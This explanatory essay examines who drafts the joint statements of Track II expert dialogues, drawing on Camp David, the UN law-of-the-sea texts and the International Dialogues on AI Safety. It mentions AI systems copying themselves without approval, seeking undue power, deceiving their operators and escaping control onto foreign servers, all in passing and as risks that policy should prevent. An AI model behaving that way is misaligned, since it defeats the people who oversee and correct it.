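# Who Writes the Joint Statements of Expert Dialogues Between Rival States

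## What are joint statements from rival experts, and what does it mean to hold the pen?

A joint statement from an expert dialogue is a short public text in which people from rival states, speaking for themselves and not for their governments, set out what they agree on. One such statement came out of the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that began in October 2023. A group of Chinese and Western scientists and policy experts signed it in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five "red lines", things no AI system should ever do, such as copying itself without human approval or helping someone design weapons of mass destruction.

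The research organisation FAR.AI, whose project the Safe AI Forum (SAIF) ran the meeting, reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that the first day's discussion "culminated in a consensus statement", but did not say who drafted it. Somebody wrote a first version, and somebody decided which objections would change it. Controlling a text in this way is called holding the pen, and it affects how much a reader can infer from the signatures. The five red lines are evidence of what the signers think if they worked out the list together, but if a few people wrote it beforehand and the rest signed, it is much weaker evidence, showing only what the rest could tolerate.

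### Talks without governments

The Beijing meeting was a Track II dialogue, an unofficial meeting of influential people from rival states or groups who speak for themselves and not for their governments. Joseph Montville, then at the US State Department, coined the term in 1981 to distinguish such contacts from Track I, the official diplomacy of states. As researchers at Princeton University restate his definition, the talks help official leaders by exploring possible solutions without formal bargaining. They may also try to influence public opinion so that leaders can more safely take risks for peace.

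Peter Jones writes in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* that Track II "defies easy definition". But in an article for Canadian Government Executive, he firmly states that participants do not represent a state and should never act as though they do. In a back channel, by contrast, governments send people with instructions but keep the talks quiet. The two are often confused, and the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) even gives "back channel" as a common name for Track II. When serving officials join in a personal capacity, practitioners call it Track 1.5. The Beijing dialogue was close to Track 1.5, since its 24 signers included UK government officials and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

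Experts also differ in how far they speak for themselves. Guest, Aird and Heide wrote *International AI safety dialogues* (2023) for people who organise such meetings. They expected Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government, on average, than American ones. That may limit what the Chinese participants can say, and it affects how others hear them. Soviet scientists were in a similar position at the Pugwash Conferences, the Cold War meetings on nuclear arms control.

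Much of the method comes from the problem-solving workshop, a small, private, facilitated Track II meeting in which adversaries analyse a conflict together instead of bargaining over it. The former Australian diplomat John Burton pioneered these workshops, and the social psychologist Herbert Kelman used them for meetings between Israelis and Palestinians. *The Problem-Solving Workshop* (Kelman and Cohen) describes how the setting, agenda and ground rules are all designed to encourage analysis. *Conducting Track II Peacemaking* (Burgess and Burgess, 2010), a practitioners' handbook, describes the usual format as perhaps ten or twenty people meeting for three to seven days somewhere quiet, such as a university campus, with several rounds a year.

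There is less agreement about what a workshop should produce. Rouhana, who ran workshops with Kelman, pointed out in *Interactive Conflict Resolution* (2000) that Burton wanted a solution to the conflict, which the participants would relay to the decision makers who had picked them. Most later practitioners left the goal vague. Burgess and Burgess see the main aim as getting new ideas into official talks, and they use that aim to distinguish workshops from plain dialogues, which mostly try to mend relationships.

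Many of these meetings run under the Chatham House Rule, named after the London think tank. In Chatham House's wording, participants may use what they hear but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or of anyone else present. RFF's *Chatham House Rule*, a note on events at the research institute Resources for the Future, dates the Rule to 1927. People tend to remember that the Rule protects speakers but forget that it also covers attendance. This matters for a joint statement because a list of signers normally reveals who was in the room, so each signer has to agree to give up that protection. The Rule also covers drafting sessions, so participants may not tell outsiders who proposed or blocked a clause. For any meeting that keeps the Rule, it is therefore hard, by design, to find out who wrote the statement.

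### Why people who represent nobody want a common text

Somebody who speaks only for themselves cannot commit a government to anything. A joint text from two dozen such people might therefore look pointless.

Guest and colleagues give the best reason to think otherwise. Suppose American and Chinese developers would each adopt some safety measure if the other side did, but each believes the other side won't. A public text showing that experts in both countries worry about the same risks gives everyone some reason to doubt that belief. Separate national statements would do this less well, because readers could suspect that the two groups meant different things by the same words.

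Another, more mundane reason is that a page of text is easy to pass on. Jones notes that officials are instinctively wary of ideas from outside the bureaucracy, partly because they fear losing control of an issue. Jones also notes that Track II organisers recruit retired senior officials so that an idea gets a hearing at all. A minister can read a list of five red lines in two minutes. In Beijing, the scientists presented their list to senior Chinese officials on the second day of the meeting.

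Scientists may also have a standing that other go-betweens lack. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that scientists are used to scrutiny and comfortable admitting uncertainty, so their exchanges can make a dispute less political. It cites the Beijing meeting as one example, but also warns that policymakers can co-opt, reframe or blame supposedly independent experts. The International Telecommunication Union's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) goes further and credits Track II statements on AI, including Beijing's, with having informed later official negotiations. But "informed" is vague. It could mean that a diplomat changed a clause because of a statement, or only that an aide included the statement in a briefing.

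### Who does what

The convener is the organisation or person that starts the meeting, raises the money and chooses the participants. In Beijing this was SAIF. The facilitator runs the discussion, and a rapporteur takes notes and turns them into a record. The host institution supplies the venue and often the local standing that makes people willing to come. SAIF's host partner was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which Guest and colleagues describe as a quasi-government organisation that is funded by the central and municipal governments and is a leading developer of advanced AI models. Participants join the discussion, and signers put their names to the resulting statement. These can be different people, since a participant can decline to sign and a convener can collect names from people who never came.

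The convener depends on a funder, who Burgess and Burgess say usually has the ultimate power because the project ends when the money runs out. Some funders leave every design decision to the practitioner, while others look for someone to carry out a process they have already designed. Jones says a convener should refuse money that comes with conditions and be open about who is paying.

In a small field, one person usually holds several of these roles. Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Yaqin and Stuart Russell co-initiated the first IDAIS meeting, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* also lists Bengio and Zhang as signers of each of the first three statements. BAAI's leaders signed the statement from the meeting they hosted. Fynn Heide, one of the three people behind the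 2023 guide for organisers, helped develop the first IDAIS meeting in the month the guide came out and then co-founded SAIF with Conor McGurk, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

None of this is improper, but the signature of someone who helped start the series is poor evidence that the discussion persuaded anybody.

The facilitator's influence is easy to miss because it comes before there is any text. Guest and colleagues, following Jones, want facilitators to introduce research findings that some participants don't know, point out when people are talking past each other, and comment on how the meeting is going. Their guide also lists policies worth discussing, including licences for the largest training runs, safety tests before release and the tracking of large computing clusters, and recommends that participants have a sense of "co-creating"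 the result. The Beijing text includes a measure similar to the licences, compulsory registration of large training runs. The idea was common in the field by then, so the overlap proves little about who wrote what. But it does show how a group's conclusions can come to resemble a convener's reading list without anyone dictating the text.

### Four powers of the pen

Holding the pen is really a bundle of four powers, and they can sit with different people.

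Whoever writes the first draft picks the subjects, because readers of a draft mostly react to what is on the page. The Beijing text has five red lines. Anyone who wanted a sixth would have had to notice that it was missing, write it and defend it against people already content with five.

Then the comments come in and conflict, and someone has to decide between them. The Beijing signers agreed that no AI system should act to "unduly" increase its power and influence, which forbids less than the same sentence would without "unduly". The word may have been there from the start, or it may have been added to secure someone's signature, but either way a person with authority over the text let it stand.

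Fixing the final wording and the title affects the substance of a joint statement. The title is what most people will see, and "consensus statement on red lines" makes a stronger claim than "notes from a discussion of AI risk." In a dialogue between Chinese and English speakers, the final edit may also include translation. Guest and colleagues warn that some AI safety terms carry different nuances in the two languages. A signer who reads only one of the languages has to trust whoever matched the two versions.

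The fourth power is deciding who signs and when the text appears. If one participant keeps objecting to a sentence, the convener can change it or publish without that person's name. Timing lets some readers see the text before others. The Beijing scientists presented their proposal to officials on 11 March, six days before the 17 March date on FAR.AI's public announcement.

Someone who only signs has none of these powers but can refuse to sign. How much leverage that gives them depends on how prominent they are. A convener will rewrite a paragraph to keep a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, but a less prominent signer has less bargaining power.

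### What comes out of the room

A signed statement is only one possible product, and the most demanding one.

| Output | What it is | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The meeting ends and participants take home what they learned | Nobody |
| Private memo | A confidential paper for officials or other chosen readers | Its writers |
| Readout | A short public report of what the group discussed, usually without attribution and without endorsement by participants | The organisers |
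| Chair's summary | An account of the meeting on the chair's authority alone, which binds no participant | The chair |
| Consensus statement | A text that the named signers endorse as a whole | Every signer |

A dialogue can succeed without publishing anything. Guest and colleagues expected much of a safety dialogue's influence to come from participants talking privately to their own institutions, and they recommended only that organisers "consider" a public readout. Rosarie Tucci of USIP writes that some dialogues aim to improve relationships, while others aim to produce a draft agreement or a joint statement. Tucci also lists confidential briefings and memos among the ways to pass ideas to officials. In practice, the line between a readout and a joint statement is blurred. The readout that Guest and colleagues had in mind could recommend policies that participants want adopted, which makes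 it nearly a consensus statement without the participants' names.

Who holds the pen matters most for signed statements, the last row of the table. A participant who dislikes a sentence in a chair's summary can say that it is the chair's opinion. But signing a statement endorses the whole text, so someone who firmly believes in four of the red lines and doubts the fifth cannot show the difference.

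A signed statement is a commitment, so it conflicts with the purpose of a workshop, which is to let people explore ideas without committing to them. Jones describes participants stepping back from official positions and trying out ideas they would not want to see in the press. Someone can say "suppose we accepted inspections" on Tuesday and take it back on Wednesday. But if everyone knows that a text is due on Thursday, the same remark starts to sound like an opening offer. Guest and colleagues ask for collaborative truth-seeking instead of negotiation, but two sides are negotiating when they settle the wording of a statement both must sign, even if they are friendly about it.

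Well-connected participants give a statement its weight, but they are also the most likely to stay close to official thinking. Jones calls this the autonomy dilemma and offers no solution beyond staying alert to it. Rouhana saw a related difficulty when participants went home. Because they were afraid of seeming to side with the enemy, they might repackage what they had learned and qualify it until it lost much of its force. When participants draft a joint text, they do that hedging during the meeting, where each side can at least see which words the other cannot use at home.

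## How does a discussion become a text that everyone will sign?

Practitioners' handbooks contain little about drafting. Burgess and Burgess cover venues, funders, icebreakers and the press, but give no steps for writing a joint text. Some practitioners don't see drafting as their job. In Duke University's *Viewing Conflicts as Problems to Be Solved Can Help Diplomacy*, Jones says it is wrong to picture Track II as people "secretly hammering out an agreement", which is what governments do. Organisers who want a statement anyway can borrow from official diplomacy, where negotiators have used much the same steps for decades.

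### From notes to signatures

The convener's staff often write the first draft before anyone arrives. They read the participants' papers, telephone a few participants and produce a page or two. This saves time, which is usually short. The Beijing group, for example, agreed on its statement on the first day. Going first also gives the drafter an advantage, which experimenters have tried to measure.

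Organisers can also begin with a blank page and have the rapporteur collect points of agreement during the discussion. After each session, the rapporteur reads back a few sentences and asks whether anyone objects. Guest and colleagues similarly recommend that facilitators restate a participant's view to check that they have understood it, and point out areas of agreement before exploring disagreements. The rapporteur's list comes from the participants, but it is weaker than it looks because people let remarks pass in conversation that they would never sign.

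A small group then turns the list into sentences. Burgess and Burgess suggest giving a technical or politically charged issue to a few willing people with the relevant expertise. Jones would also choose people who talk easily with each other. His example, reported by Guest and colleagues, is a group of Indian and Pakistani submariners who might resolve a deadlock in the full meeting. They would still have to persuade colleagues who weren't in the room to accept their wording.

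When the draft goes to all participants, a careful drafter asks them for replacement wording, because a comment like "too strong" doesn't provide text to use. If the comments go only to the drafter, nobody else knows how many people objected to a clause, and the drafter can present one person's strong objection as the view of the group. Sending all the comments to everyone prevents this, but it may restart the whole discussion by email.

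Where people can't agree, the drafter puts the disputed words in square brackets. "Developers [must] [should] report serious incidents [within 24 hours]" shows that everyone accepts reporting, that the choice between "must" and "should" is unsettled, and that at least one person opposes the deadline. Brackets let the group move on before anyone has conceded. They are also easy to add, so people add them as bargaining chips, planning to remove one pair if someone else removes another.

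At a plenary reading, the whole group goes through the text paragraph by paragraph, often on a screen, and tries to remove the brackets. The chair marks each clean paragraph as provisionally agreed. Negotiators often say that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, meaning that someone who gave way in paragraph two can withdraw the concession if paragraph six goes badly.

If time runs out, the chair can send round a final version with a deadline, after which silence counts as consent. Diplomats call this a silence procedure, and anyone who objects "breaks silence" by writing to the chair. The UN General Assembly turned to it in March 2020, when the pandemic stopped delegates from meeting, and gave states at least 72 hours to object. Because only objectors have to respond, the procedure suits foreign ministries, which have staff to catch such emails, better than a professor who may miss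 the deadline while on a long flight. Silence may be enough to approve minor edits, but a convener needs a participant's explicit consent to print their name.

At signature, each participant can only accept or reject the text. Burgess and Burgess want confidential discussions to stay private unless all the participants agree to release a statement. Under that rule, even participants who don't intend to sign can stop publication.

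### The one-text procedure

Brackets work badly when each side brings its own complete draft, because every change then looks like a concession. Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, promoted the one-text procedure to avoid this problem. In *Getting to Yes* (1981), Fisher and William Ury explain it with a couple who want to build a house but have quite different designs in mind. Their architect asks what each feature is for, such as whether a bay window is for the sun or the view, instead of asking them to compromise between two plans. The architect then lists what each of them seems to need and asks what is wrong with the list. Next comes a rough sketch, which the couple are again asked only to criticize, and then a better one. When the architect can find no further improvement, the couple are asked to accept or reject the finished plan.

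People find it easier to criticise a draft than to make concessions, and the drafter learns from their criticism what they need. They also hate to concede anything before they know what they will get in return. Under the one-text procedure, they decide only once, at the end, when they can see the whole bargain. Fisher and Ury add that a mediator can start without anyone's permission, by writing a draft and asking for criticism.

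In *International Negotiation*, a volume from a 1983 conference, Fisher said that mediators get their power from knowing both sides' interests and finding an ingenious way to fit them together. He criticized Alexander Haig, the US Secretary of State, for spending hours during the Falklands dispute getting Britain and Argentina to clarify their positions. Fisher thought this made agreement harder, because the positions were much further apart than the interests. A drafter who starts by asking each side for its preferred wording is likely to make the same mistake.

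The one-text procedure fits awkwardly with the tradition that much of Track II comes from. CIPS's *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty* describes Burton's workshops, in which the facilitator helps the parties develop their own proposals and does not propose solutions. A drafter who writes the proposal is doing what Burton's facilitators tried to avoid. Burgess and Burgess call the two styles "prescriptive" and "elicitive". They say the prescriptive style is usually quicker but can ignore what the participants know, and that many practitioners mix the two. A one-text drafter can mix them by taking the content from participants and supplying only the order and the wording, but the drafter still chooses which criticisms to accept.

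### Camp David, 1978

The method was most famously used at the summit Jimmy Carter held with Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel in September 1978. According to *Remembering Roger Fisher* (Kluwer Mediation Blog, 2012), Fisher suggested a single negotiating text to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, and Carter then wrote solutions for the others to critique.

The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the summit describes two American teams that helped Carter. His political team negotiated with the senior Egyptians and Israelis. Five experts, working under Vance, stayed in touch with their counterparts and produced what Vance's memoirs call "draft formulations to bridge the differences".

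Sadat opened with an Egyptian paper that Begin found unacceptable. The Americans then wrote their own text rather than ask Israel for a counter-draft. They showed it to the Israelis first, revised it, and then showed it to the Egyptians. Fisher and Ury count some twenty-three drafts in thirteen days. Large gaps in the official record make it hard to reconstruct who changed what, but the U.S. State Department lists several files of annotated drafts, including one that the American ambassador to Israel kept.

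Egypt and Israel could object to the American text, ask for deletions, suggest words or threaten to leave, but neither could make its own draft the basis of discussion. In the second week Carter went through the wording with one legally trained adviser from each side, Aharon Barak of Israel and Osama el-Baz of Egypt, and did the drafting himself.

One dispute was over a phrase from UN Security Council Resolution 242 of 1967, "the inadmissibility of the acquisition of territory by war". The American draft included it, and Begin wanted it out. The final text cites Resolution 242 "in all its parts" and prints the resolution as an annex, so the document Begin signed contains the phrase only as part of the quoted resolution.

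Fisher's architect has no stake in the house, but Carter had a large stake in the agreement, and both governments badly wanted American support. In his memoirs Carter calls himself a "mediator and active negotiator" and says that Sadat seemed to trust him too much and Begin not enough. An academic drafting a joint statement has no such leverage. Camp David is good evidence that a single text can keep a hard negotiation in order, but much weaker evidence that the method alone would get reluctant people to sign.

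### One text for 150 states

The UN conference on the law of the sea had turned to a single text three years earlier, mainly because some 150 states can't usefully discuss 150 proposals. In the spring of 1975, after six weeks of deadlock in Geneva, the delegates asked the chairs of the three main committees to write one text each. Lake's *Report on the Third Session of the U.N. Conference* calls this an "expedient" that let delegates go home with something to show for their work.

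In a disclaimer at the front of the United Nations' *Informal Single Negotiating Text* (1975), the conference's president described the text as a procedural device and a basis for negotiation, not an accepted compromise, and said that delegations remained free to propose amendments. Governments could therefore work from the chairs' wording without having to defend or disown it.

According to *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea* (Stevenson and Oxman, 1975), the chairs had very different material to work from. The second committee, which dealt with territorial waters, straits and economic zones, started from a paper written a year earlier that set out a few clear alternatives on almost every issue. Its chair could also draw on texts from informal groups, including a group of legal experts from about 40 countries.

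The first committee, on deep-sea mining, fared worse. The chair of its working group drafted a scheme that reserved some areas of seabed for states and others for a new international authority. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, rejected the scheme, and with little time left he deleted it. His first draft on the authority's structure was close to the developing countries' positions. He then consulted privately and revised it, but the revision missed the deadline. The published text gave six of the 36 seats on the authority's council to states with large investments, advanced technology or heavy imports, while the revision would have given at least nine to the developed countries.

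Stevenson led the American delegation and Oxman represented the United States in the second committee, so they predictably preferred that committee's text and regretted the missing revision. But they were right that much of the single text would last, since the 1982 convention kept the 12-mile territorial sea and the 200-mile economic zone. The United States refused to sign the convention because of its seabed provisions. A missed deadline in 1975 can't explain much of that refusal, because delegates rewrote those provisions several times between then and 1982.

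As the text developed, the conference gave individual drafters less freedom. The United Nations' *Memorandum by the President of the Conference on document A/CONF.62/WP.10* (1977) records that the president and the three chairs wrote the next combined version as a team. In 1978 the conference decided that nobody could revise the text on their own initiative, and that any change needed widespread and substantial support in the full meeting. A dialogue of twenty people could likewise give one drafter wide freedom early on and almost none in the last round.

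### What it costs to close a gap in wording

Drafters have a few ways to get past a disputed phrase, and all of them lose some meaning. The most common is to replace the phrase with a more general term that covers what both sides want. Under the United Nations text of 1975, states must take "appropriate measures" on rules to protect human life in seabed mining. Nobody could object to that wording or easily prove that a state had failed to comply. Another article in the same text is more specific. It requires timely notice of seabed installations through Notices to Mariners or other generally recognised means, so a ship's captain could tell if the warning never came.

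Replacing "must" with "should" in a treaty can remove a legal obligation. On the last day of the Paris climate talks in 2015, the American delegation found that a clause on rich countries' emissions targets contained "shall" where it expected "should". The stronger word might have forced the US government to seek approval from a hostile Senate. The secretariat read out the change to "should" as a technical correction, and the meeting adopted the agreement. An unofficial statement has no legal force, but weakening its wording still loses information, because a reader who sees "should" can't tell whether all the signers thought a measure merely desirable, or whether twenty wanted "must" and one refused.

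A non-exhaustive list lets drafters stop arguing about what to include. The 1975 text calls for measures to transfer technology to developing countries, "including, inter alia" (Latin for "among other things") easier access to patents. A government that wanted another item on such a list can say that the opening words cover it, and a government that opposed the item can say that the drafters left it out on purpose. If that item was the main subject of the dispute, the disagreement remains unresolved.

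Deliberate ambiguity goes further, since both sides know that they read the same words differently. After Camp David, Carter wrote Begin a letter acknowledging that Begin would read "Palestinian people" as "Palestinian Arabs", and that Israel would understand "West Bank" as "Judea and Samaria". Burgess and Burgess explain that negotiators do this because somebody may walk out if they push for more detail. Lower-level officials later have to sort out the meaning without the mediators' help. The Camp David terms for Sinai were fairly precise and led to a peace treaty in March 1979. The terms for the Palestinians relied on phrases such as "full autonomy", and the talks that followed stalled. The Palestinian question was also much harder, so the vague wording probably reflected the disagreement as much as it caused the talks to stall.

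Some words cannot be replaced with vaguer ones. In *International Negotiation*, the American diplomat Harold Saunders recalls a senior leader of the Palestine Liberation Organization saying of a US peace plan in 1983 that adding one word, "self-determination," would change everything. A softer synonym would not have worked, because the word meant recognition as a people.

Ambiguity can also be accidental, in which case a facilitator should clear it up. During the nuclear negotiations between the United States and Iran, the Iranians kept saying that Americans did not respect Iran, while the Americans talked about uranium enrichment. According to Duke University, Jones, who was facilitating some of the talks, asked the Iranians what they meant by "respect", and the question took up the rest of the day. A drafter who had written "mutual respect" into a text would have got quick agreement to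 the words without settling what they meant.

Deleting a disputed passage is the cleanest way to reach an agreed text and the hardest to detect. Someone who reads only the final statement can't tell that the group discussed inspections for a whole afternoon and then cut the paragraph. A visible gap is more informative because it shows readers what remained unsettled. The 1975 seabed text, for example, limits certain mining sites to "no more than" a row of dots, which the drafters left in place of a figure.

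### Why a second language reopens settled points

A vague word in one language may have no equally vague equivalent in the other. The translator then has to pick a meaning, and the side that dislikes the choice has to argue again about a point it thought was settled.

Resolution 242 is the standard example. The English version calls for Israel's withdrawal "from territories occupied" in the 1967 war, without "the", so Israel could argue that it need not leave all of them. French grammar requires an article there, and "des territoires occupés" reads more naturally as "from the occupied territories". The 1979 US-China communiqué also differs between languages. In the English text, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, while the Chinese text has *chengren*, which normally means "recognises". American officials told the Senate that they regarded the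 English as binding.

A statement on AI has this problem from its first line, because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". Chinese readers can therefore take a sentence about AI safety to be about protecting the state as well. Guest and colleagues report that small translation errors have already contributed to American misunderstandings of Chinese AI policy. They suggest that experts write a shared glossary, as Americans and Chinese have done for nuclear security. A glossary helps most if it exists before drafting starts. The safest way to draft is then to write both language versions in parallel and treat neither as final until both are done, although this may double the number of arguments.

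### An invented example

In an invented case, experts from two rival states, A and B, want their joint statement to include a sentence about telling foreign authorities when something goes wrong with an AI system. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained system, and anyone who steals them can run it.

| Draft | Objections | Drafter's change | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "A developer must notify the authorities of every affected state within 24 hours of a serious AI incident, including loss of control and theft of model weights." | A: our companies may not report directly to a foreign government. B: reporting a theft advertises a weakness. | Makes states responsible, cuts theft and replaces "including" with "such as" | A government can sit on a developer's report, and nobody knows whether theft counts |
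| 2. "States must notify the authorities of other affected states within 24 hours of a serious AI incident, such as loss of control." | A: unofficial experts can't tell states what they must do. B: after 24 hours nobody knows what happened. | Replaces "must" with "should" and the deadline with "promptly" | The strength of the demand, and any way to say that a notice came late |
| 3. "States should promptly notify the authorities of other affected states of a serious AI incident, such as loss of control." | A: the sentence must exempt military systems. B: we can't sign anything that mentions military systems. | Asks for "appropriate channels" and deletes the example | The request to notify anyone |
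| 4. "States should establish appropriate channels for the timely exchange of information about serious AI incidents." | None. Both sides sign. | | |

Suppose a company in A loses control of a model at noon on Monday, and the model copies itself onto servers in B. Under the first draft, the company has to tell B's authorities by noon on Tuesday. Under the fourth, A complies if a hotline exists, even if nobody uses it. Each change was small and had a sensible reason, so signers who compare each draft only with the one before may not notice how much the sentence has changed. The last version still has some value, because officials could build a hotline, and it is hard to warn anyone quickly without one.

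A drafter who followed Fisher would have asked why each side objected. B objected to the 24-hour deadline because it worried about false alarms. The drafter could have addressed that worry and kept the deadline by asking for a first notice within 24 hours, marked as unconfirmed, and a full report later. The dispute over military systems is harder because A and B disagree about substance, which better wording won't change. They can sign the vague sentence, each knowing how the other reads it, or leave the point out of the statement. Guest and colleagues suggest that a readout can list the questions on which participants reached no consensus, so that researchers and funders know where more work would help.

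## Who wrote the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety?

The organisers' accounts of the first four IDAIS meetings name no drafter, and neither do Tsinghua University's two reports on the fifth. They quote the founders on why the meetings matter, but not on how the statements were written. Outsiders therefore have to infer who drafted the statements from dates, signature lists and the wording itself. This evidence suggests that a small group around the organisers prepared much of the wording, probably in English, and that the other signers then adjusted it. The evidence is circumstantial, and some of it fits other explanations nearly as well.

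### The five meetings

Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang convened the first meeting at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The ITU dates it to 18–20 October 2023. FAR.AI wrote in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) that it "organized and facilitated" the event, in partnership with the Ditchley Foundation and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's research group at Berkeley.

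Nineteen people signed the text, which appears in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They asked governments to monitor large data centres, require independent audits and make developers register powerful models. They wanted leading developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also called for the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed certain red lines, which they did not specify. CHAI says only that attendees "produced a joint statement" and does not identify who drafted it. Heide, the press contact, had a FAR.AI address and signed as a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI. A signed statement went further than the public readout that Guest and colleagues, including Heide, had suggested to organisers that month.

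SAIF and BAAI held the second meeting at a Beijing hotel on 10–11 March 2024. The IDAIS text includes the five red lines and a plan for enforcing them. Each government would register large training runs, and an international audit would check whether its rules met a global standard. Countries that fell short would lose access to global markets.

The third meeting was in Venice in September 2024, with the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, as SAIF's partner. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) made three proposals. States would agree on how to prepare for AI emergencies. Before deploying the most capable models, developers would have to present a "safety case", a quantitative analysis good enough to convince scientists that a system is safe. New funds would pay for research into verifying developers' and states' safety claims.

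SAIF held the fourth meeting in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025, with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It was about AI systems that deceive the people who run them. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the signers called for mandatory safety evaluations, "Global Verifiable Red Lines" with an international body to support them, and research into systems that are safe by design. The organisers wrote that the dialogue "culminated in" a consensus statement, the same phrase they had used for Beijing.

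SAIF held the fifth meeting at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative as co-host. The Initiative's director, Robert Trager, had signed the previous three statements. Earlier statements had focused on AI systems escaping human control, but the London signers wrote mainly about people using AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and mentioned loss of control briefly at the end. They asked for a legal compact under which models with dangerous hacking abilities would have to pass tests before release, and for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. The full text is in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a page from Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), which Zhang founded.

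Tsinghua University reports that the scientists and governance experts in London "drafted and signed" the statement over the three days. This is the clearest claim of joint drafting for any of the meetings. Tsinghua AIR had published an almost identical sentence in Chinese a week earlier, so both probably came from the same press material. Even if the sentence is accurate, it could describe anything from thirty people writing the text together to thirty people commenting on a draft that SAIF brought.

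### What the timing suggests

The group had about a day in Beijing before it met officials. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists also spent that day sharing research agendas and discussing possible regulation. The statement is a little over 600 words long. Two or three people could write that much in an evening, but it would be harder for 24 people to agree on it in that time.

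A prepared draft would explain the speed. The Ditchley signers had already called for registration, red lines, proof from developers that their systems would not cross them, and the one-third budget share, so whoever wrote the Beijing text could have started from the Ditchley one and added a list. This is an inference. Another reasonable explanation is that the participants settled only the five headings on the first day, showed those to the officials, and left the rest for later. The Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks* describes the statement as "issued in the days after the meeting". The published text is dated 11 March, so a reader can't tell whether its wording changed between the presentation to officials and the public announcement six days later.

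The case for advance preparation is stronger for Venice. That statement is just over 1,300 words, about twice the length of Beijing's, and contains a detailed scheme for testing and auditing models. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) says the work on it took place in the first half of a three-day event. The organisers' version, which Tsinghua AIR also carries, says the first day's discussions became "the basis" of the statement. It lists that day's session topics as early warning thresholds, AI safety institutes, verification and international governance mechanisms, all of which are prominent in the finished text. Whoever set the agenda had therefore chosen most of the statement's subjects, even if nobody had drafted any of it beforehand.

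In March 2026, a month before the London meeting, Heide led a SAIF delegation to Tsinghua to discuss AI safety with Yao and others. The visit may have been partly preparation for London, as a way to try out a draft on one of the founders. But the delegation also gave a seminar there, which could explain the trip on its own.

The gaps between the meetings and the release of their statements are harder to interpret. The Ditchley statement came out 11 days after the talks ended, on the eve of the UK's AI Safety Summit, and CHAI mentions the summit in the first sentence of its announcement. A wish for publicity would be enough to explain that delay. Tsinghua AIR posted both language versions of the London statement on 27 May, 38 days after the meeting closed, but the statement may have been released earlier, because university news pages are often slow.

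If the London text really was held for five weeks, the most likely reasons are translation and the need for some signatories to get permission to sign. A professor can usually sign a statement without asking anyone, but an executive at an AI company or the head of a state-backed laboratory may need approval. A lawyer or press officer who reads the draft may ask for changes, so some of the wording could come from people who did not attend the meeting. No public evidence shows that this happened at any IDAIS meeting.

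### Who signed

The organisers, people from the institutions that host the meetings, and the four founders all sign the statements. The table counts each person once, using the lists published by IDAIS and, for one name missing from them, FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

| Meeting | Signers | Founders | SAIF and FAR.AI | Others from host bodies | Share of all signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
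| Ditchley Park, 2023 | 19 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 32% |
| Beijing, 2024 | 24 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 38% |
| Venice, 2024 | 32 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 31% |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 32 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 38% |

So about a third of the signatures on each statement come from people who started the series, ran it or hosted the meeting. In Beijing the three host signers were BAAI's founding chairman, its chairman and its director. In Venice the host signer was Dawn Nakagawa, the president of the Berggruen Institute. In Shanghai the host signers were researchers at the two host institutes. Many of these people are experts themselves, and it would be odd to ask Yao or Russell not to sign. Still, a newspaper reader who sees "32 experts agree" will probably not guess that four of them work for the organiser and its former parent.

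Seven people signed all four of these statements: the four founders, Heide, Adam Gleave (who runs FAR.AI), and Gillian Hadfield (a law professor now at Johns Hopkins). If one group carried wording from each text to the next, these seven are the obvious candidates. SAIF's staff are candidates too. By Venice, SAIF's signers included two policy researchers, Saad Siddiqui and Isabella Duan, whose jobs would normally include preparing policy text. But a job title is weak evidence, because people in many other roles could have done the same work.

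Not all the signers appear to have taken part in the whole discussion. By the organisers' account, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland who signed in Venice, joined with a group of policymakers on the second day, when the scientists presented a statement based on the first day's talks. She may have asked for changes, but more probably she endorsed a text that other people had largely finished.

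It is less clear whether Hinton attended in person. FAR.AI lists him as a participant in the March 2024 Beijing meeting, and he signed the statement. But Concordia AI's newsletter *Special Edition* (2025) says that his trip in July 2025 "appears to be" his first visit to China. Concordia AI is a Beijing-based consultancy whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement. If the newsletter is right, Hinton must have joined the Beijing meeting by video or signed remotely.

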